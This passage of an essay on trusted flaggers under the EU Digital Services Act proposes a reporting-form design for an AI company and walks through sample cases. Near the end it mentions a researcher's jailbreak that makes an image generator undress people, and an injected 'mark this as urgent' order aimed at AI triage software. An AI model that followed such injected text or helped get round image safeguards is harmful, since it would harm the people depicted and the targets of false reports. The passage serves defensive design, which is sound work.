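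The status also costs money. One of the organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed spent more than 200 hours applying for it, and several had no extra budget for the work. e-Enfance spends an average of 60 to 75 minutes on each report. A scheme that relies on unpaid expertise will tend to favour companies and trade bodies that can afford to take part, and victims' groups may drop out. Organisations like those interviewed can also help targets. One had helped owners of credible accounts restore them after somebody misused the reporting system.

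The main dispute about trusted flaggers concerns governments. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public social media posts and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex would look for content about people-smuggling and for disinformation about migration, and could ask national authorities to order removals. EFF and 27 other rights groups asked the Commission to withdraw the plan, according to *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026).

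The Commission replies, correctly, that platforms would still have the legal right to decide what to remove, but a platform that refused a notice from Frontex might expect an order to follow. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 recommend that authorities with the power to order removals not be trusted flaggers, because platforms may confuse a notice with an order. Frontex would only request orders, so the recommendation may not cover it, but platforms could still confuse its notices with orders.

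In their response to the draft, EFF and Article 19 (2026) argued that law enforcement bodies should generally not have trusted flagger status. Independence can also fail without police involvement. Hungary's media authority awards trusted flagger status and also runs the country's only trusted flagger, according to Lakmusz's *The Hungarian Media Authority favoured its own ranks* (2026).

Some American politicians object to the whole system. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) accuses the Commission of weaponizing the Digital Services Act against political speech, humour and satire. In December 2025, the US government barred the two managing directors of HateAid, a German trusted flagger, from entering the country (HateAid, 2025). In their reply, *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the committee's Democrats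 cite the Commission's figure that platforms make more than 99% of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their own terms.

The 99% figure shows that outside notices are a small part of moderation, but a government would need only a few to silence its most prominent critics. e-Enfance's results are better evidence against the censorship charge, because platforms refuse so many of its notices that they plainly don't treat them as orders. They might treat notices from a border agency differently. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* proposes that government-affiliated flaggers reapply every two years, and that platforms publish separate rejection rates for them. An unusually low rejection rate for government notices would then be a reason to investigate.

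An AI company can run a similar scheme without waiting for a regulator, as many platforms do. A Commission study found 47 voluntary schemes, which often chose members for their reputation (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Checking a random sample of an applicant's past reports would be a fairer test and would let in small, little-known groups.

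### Sorting reports without losing them

Grouping duplicate reports takes fewer resources than any other defence against a flood of them, and it helps with valid reports too. Five of the 14 production companies that replied to Gyawali and colleagues asked for one batch of reports a day, because individual notices could overwhelm their analysts. A daily batch works for reports of pirated films but would be too slow for reports of intimate images. Grouping mostly burdens people whose complaint resembles many others but differs in one important detail.

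AI can sort reports that are not duplicates. Gyawali and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise posts offering pirated video, and it was right 98% of the time. This is weak evidence of how well AI would detect false reports. A larger model had labelled the piracy examples, so the score partly measures agreement between two models. The small model also only had to identify what a post contained, not judge whether a complaint about it was true, and nobody wrote the posts to fool it. A proper test would mix genuine reports with false ones from people paid to get past the filter, then let those people see the results and try again.

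Until an operator has such results for its own system, it should let AI raise a report's priority but not reject the report. A report at the bottom of a long queue may still never reach a reviewer, so people should read a random sample of the reports that the AI ranks lowest. If they read 299 and find none valid, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the low-ranked reports are valid. Among 4,000 such reports, that could still mean 40 people with a real problem. Weekly samples would also show whether attackers had learned to write reports that the AI ranks highly.

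### Notice, appeals and archives

The target of a false report is the person most able to expose it, and telling them about a restriction gives them a chance to do so. Press Gazette had to learn from other people that Google had removed its articles. The notice should quote the claim and the evidence but omit the sender's name when the report concerns abuse. Even then, an abuser may guess who complained, so the form should warn victims of this risk before they submit it.

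A different reviewer should handle each appeal and look at the evidence before seeing the first decision. Platforms already reverse many decisions when users object, but dishonest users can appeal too. One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms had taken down some large pages three times and were now restoring them again. A second successful appeal should prompt a senior reviewer to settle the case and record the reasons, so that later reviewers can use them.

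Europe's outside dispute bodies can review a decision after that, though they have been slow and platforms can ignore their rulings.

Public archives of notices help outsiders spot patterns that a busy reviewer misses, such as identical wording in notices from supposedly different companies. Reports about intimate images should stay out of these archives, since even a redacted notice can lead people to the picture. An operator should also withhold reports of a flaw until it has fixed the flaw.

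### A public form for an AI company

Suppose a company runs a chatbot, an image generator and a public gallery where users post their generated pictures. Anyone can open the company's reporting form, with or without an account, from an image, a chatbot's answer or the home page. The person reporting first selects whether the report concerns an intimate image, something else in the gallery, or a fault in the AI. That choice determines the remaining questions and limits what the report can trigger before a person reads it.

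People using the intimate-image route provide only what the law requires, and their report can trigger a hold. People using the gallery route state which rule the item breaks and where, and their report goes into the queue. People using the fault route provide the prompts, the answer, the model version and how they reached the model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the user's location, because laws differ. When somebody reports an answer from inside a conversation, the company can fill in most of these details with the user's permission.

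Senders can give an email address or use an anonymous mailbox, which they open with a case number and a password. Each of the three routes has its own reviewers, so a flood of complaints about the chatbot can't delay an intimate-image report. Software groups similar reports and ranks the groups, and people make every final decision.

#### A victim of a deepfake

At 10 p.m., a woman finds an AI-generated sexual picture of herself in the gallery. Although she has no account, she can open the form from the picture, where she signs a statement that she did not consent and gives an email address. Software confirms that the picture appears sexual, and the company hides it within a minute. The next morning, a reviewer finds nothing that contradicts her statement and removes the picture and its copies, well within the 48-hour legal deadline.

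The company notifies the uploader without naming her. If he appeals with evidence that she is not the person pictured, the separate identity team contacts her while the picture stays offline. The company also checks its logs for the photograph he started from and stops the generator from using it again.

The software may fail to recognise a picture as sexual if she is wearing underwear or the image is blurred, so she needs a button that sends it straight to a person. The company can't remove copies from other websites, but the FTC encourages platforms to share codes for removed images with StopNCII.org, which helps other platforms block them. Sharing a code extends one decision to many services, so under the rule behind the ladder, the company should share it only after a person has reviewed the picture.

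Somebody with a grudge against an adult performer could use the same route to get her lawful pictures removed by claiming to be her. The performer would receive a notice and could appeal, but she might have to prove her identity to a company she doesn't trust, and she would lose income in the meantime.

#### Five thousand complaints from a rival

A competitor uses a language model to write 5,000 complaints that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses of common medicines. Each complaint comes from a different email address, so a limit on reports per sender wouldn't stop them. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 417 hours.

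The software sorts the complaints into 25 groups, one for each medicine. A reviewer reads 12 random complaints from each group, 300 in all, which takes 25 hours. Meanwhile, the company asks the chatbot the reported question about each medicine 59 times, which would very probably reveal an error that occurs 5% of the time. If the chatbot gives a dangerous dose, the company should correct the error regardless of who reported it. If it doesn't, the company keeps the complaints in the log and takes no further action.

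Reviewers could miss genuine complaints in the flood. If three of the 203 complaints about one medicine come from real patients, a random sample of 12 has an 83% chance of missing all three. The company can reduce this risk by automatically comparing each complaint with its logs and sending those that match a real conversation directly to a reviewer. But that doesn't help a patient who used the chatbot through another company's app and has no link to the conversation.

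The competitor could also hold real conversations with the chatbot before complaining, or write about thousands of different subjects so that grouping fails. Both tactics take more resources than generating text, but a determined company could still use them. Reviewers would then have to rely on random samples and accept missing some valid reports.

Dismissing real complaints is as serious a mistake as accepting false ones, and a company under attack has an excuse to dismiss them as part of a rival's campaign. An outside auditor should therefore re-examine some of the complaints before the company publicly calls them false.

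#### An anonymous researcher

A researcher finds a series of prompts that makes the image generator undress people in photographs. It works in 14 of 40 attempts. She fears the company will ban her for breaking its rules, so she submits the prompts through the anonymous mailbox without linking them to her account.

The company doesn't need to know who she is, because it can test the claim itself using pictures of invented people. If the method works 35% of the time, the chance that ten attempts all fail is about 1%. The reviewer reproduces the flaw that afternoon and asks her a follow-up question through the mailbox.

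Her report could still fail at triage. It contains instructions written to get around an AI system's safeguards, and the triage software, itself an AI system, might follow those instructions or refuse to process the report. An attacker could also hide an order such as "mark this as urgent" in a false report. The triage system should therefore be unable to read private logs, close reports or change anything else, and any report it can't process should go to a person.

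The company may also recognise the flaw and do nothing because fixing it would make its product worse. The researcher would have little leverage unless she could publish. Nine of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow public disclosure, but researchers told them that the rules on disclosure and anonymity were often unclear. The form should state a date after which she may publish, and promise not to punish testing that follows the stated rules. If she loses her password, the company can still fix the flaw, but it can't ask her whether the fix works.

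### Figures that outsiders need

Automattic already publishes useful figures about the notices of illegal content it receives, including their number, how many led to action and why, how many came from trusted flaggers, and the median time taken. An AI company should publish the following at least twice a year, separately for each route.

| Figure | What it helps outsiders see |
|---|---|
| Reports received, number of groups, and reports nobody has read | Whether a flood or a lack of staff has blocked the channel |
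| Errors in random samples of accepted and rejected reports | How often the company acts wrongly or misses a valid report |
| Median time to the first action and the final decision, and the time for the slowest tenth | Whether victims get help quickly |
| Holds that ended with the item back online, and how long they lasted | How much harm false reports do before review |
| Share of targets told, appeals received and decisions reversed | Whether targets can correct mistakes |
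| Valid reports found among those the AI ranked lowest | Whether triage is hiding genuine complaints |
| Action and rejection rates for the public, trusted flaggers and governments | Whether some senders get easier treatment |
| People who open the form but don't submit it | Whether the questions may be putting people off |

The second row needs the most work. Suppose the company received 10,000 reports and acted on 3,000. An outside auditor re-judges 400 of the accepted reports and finds 20 mistakes, then re-judges 400 of the rejected ones and finds 12 that were valid. The company probably acted wrongly about 150 times and missed about 210 valid reports. With samples this small, the number missed could be anywhere from about 120 to 360, so the company should publish the range as well.

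Response times, such as TikTok's half-hour median for digiQ's notices, mean little without these error rates. The company should also let senders compare the published data with their own records. When Sekwenz and colleagues showed trusted flaggers the EU's database of moderation decisions, one thought it contained fewer than ten reports from their organisation, which had sent dozens.

Europe's large platforms already have outside auditors, who gave many negative opinions on complaint handling, trusted flaggers and protection against misuse, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*. An AI company could ask its auditors to submit true and false test reports through the form without warning the reviewers. To learn about people who never open the form, it would have to ask a random sample of its users what harm they had seen and whether they had reported it.
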